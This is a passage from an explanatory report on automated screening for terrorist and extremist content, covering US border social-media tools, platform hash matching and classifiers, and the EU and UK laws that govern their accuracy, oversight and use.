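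The government has published little data that could replace these invented rates with real ones. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists a deployed tool that border officers use to analyse social media for threats and "admissibility concerns". An officer reviews the output, which the department says is not the sole basis for any decision. The inventory also rates the tool as high-impact. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) explains that this term covers systems whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety, and that 35 of the department's law enforcement uses are high-impact. An output can be a principal basis for a decision without being the only one, and its error rate then matters a great deal.

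New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that only 16% of the AI uses the Department of Homeland Security had bought from contractors came with any information about model performance. The department has also given different accounts of what such tools are for. In April 2025, Customs and Border Protection told 404 Media for *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media* that it used neither of the two tools in question for vetting, though the inventory entry may describe another product.

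Spitalniak (2026) reported in August 2026 that Judge Noël Wise had ruled Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional. On 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York refused to dismiss the unions' lawsuit, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group that represents them. His ruling lets the case go ahead without deciding whether the allegations are true. The unions' main complaint is that the government shouldn't be searching for these opinions at all. A more accurate classifier would not answer that complaint and might even strengthen it, since it would find more of the people who hold those opinions.

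### Automated removal by platforms

Online platforms screen far more text and video than any government, but they usually judge posts rather than people. The Home Office designed its 2018 tool for such decisions. A platform could build the tool into its upload process and stop most propaganda videos before anyone saw them. The department aimed it at smaller companies because Daesh supporters had used more than 400 platforms in 2017, 145 of them for the first time in the second half of the year, and few of those companies could afford to develop their own tools.

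Large platforms combine classifiers with matching. A program calculates a digital fingerprint, or hash, of a file that someone has judged to be terrorist content, and blocks any upload with the same or nearly the same fingerprint. Companies share these fingerprints through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body founded in 2017. Matching avoids most of the base-rate problem, because a harmless file almost never has the same fingerprint as a listed one. But if a reviewer wrongly lists a journalist's video, for example, every company that relies on the shared list may block it.

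The figures that platforms publish are of little use for judging accuracy. Meta, for example, reports how many terrorist posts it removed and what share of them it found before any user complained. If a platform removes 1,000 posts and its software found 990 of them, its "proactive rate" is 99%, even if half of the removals were mistakes and the software missed 10,000 other terrorist posts. Readers cannot calculate precision or recall from such a report.

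Objections have come mainly from users whose harmless posts were removed, such as the Palestinian radio station whose news report Meta took down, and from the Oversight Board, which criticised the blanket ban on "shaheed". In January 2025 Meta said its automated systems had made too many mistakes. It stopped using them to look for minor violations but kept them for terrorism and other serious categories, where it considers a missed post worse than a wrongful removal.

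### European Union law

The EU regulation on terrorist content online (2021/784) has applied since 7 June 2022. It covers material that incites, instructs or recruits people to commit terrorist offences, among other things. An authority in any member state can order a platform to remove such material within one hour. Research cited by the Home Office found that supporters shared a third of all links to Daesh propaganda within an hour of its release, so even an order that a platform obeys on time will often come too late.

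This gives platforms a reason to screen uploads automatically, but the regulation does not oblige them to. A platform that authorities have found to be exposed to terrorist content must take measures against that content but may choose which. If it uses automated tools, it must provide safeguards, in particular human oversight and verification, to avoid removing lawful material. The regulation exempts material published for education, journalism, art or research, or to counter terrorism. A classifier can't settle these use-or-mention cases from the words alone, so the exemption in effect requires a look at the context. Users can complain to a platform that has removed their posts, and the platform must restore the posts if the removal was unjustified.

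Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has banned the use of AI to assess the risk that someone will commit a crime if the assessment relies solely on profiling or on the person's character traits. AI may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. A police force would probably break this rule if it used a tracker like QinetiQ's to search the general public for future terrorists based only on their posts. It could use the tracker on a suspect against whom it already had evidence. The ban does not affect a classifier that only labels statements for removal.

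The Act does not apply to systems that member states use exclusively for national security, whoever operates them. Intelligence agencies, the most likely users of QinetiQ's system, could therefore fall outside the ban.

The Act allows border screening with AI that assesses whether a person who wants to enter the EU poses a security risk, but classes it as high-risk. Developers of such systems must test their accuracy, document the results and make human oversight possible, which is close to what the American inspector general asked for in 2017. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

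### British law

In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, including terrorist content, and to take proportionate steps against it. These duties have applied since March 2025. The Act also lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a platform to use accredited technology to find terrorist content that users have posted publicly. To gain accreditation, a tool must meet minimum standards of accuracy that the government has approved. Because terrorist posts are rare, these standards would need to set a maximum false positive rate as well as a minimum recall. A tool would have to be tested on a very large number of ordinary posts to show that its false positive rate is below the maximum.

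Data protection law limits what an organisation may do with screening results. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on important decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement, but it kept tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, including religious beliefs and political opinions. A system that looks for extremism will almost inevitably process both. Having an official approve every alert without examining it would probably not count as meaningful involvement. Separate rules apply to the police and the intelligence services.

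Covert surveillance of a particular person for an investigation needs formal authorisation under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 if it is likely to reveal private information. The government's code of practice says such surveillance can include repeated or systematic viewing of someone's public posts. Using a classifier to scan a million anonymous statements once might not need authorisation, but using a tracker to build a record of one named person's posts probably would.
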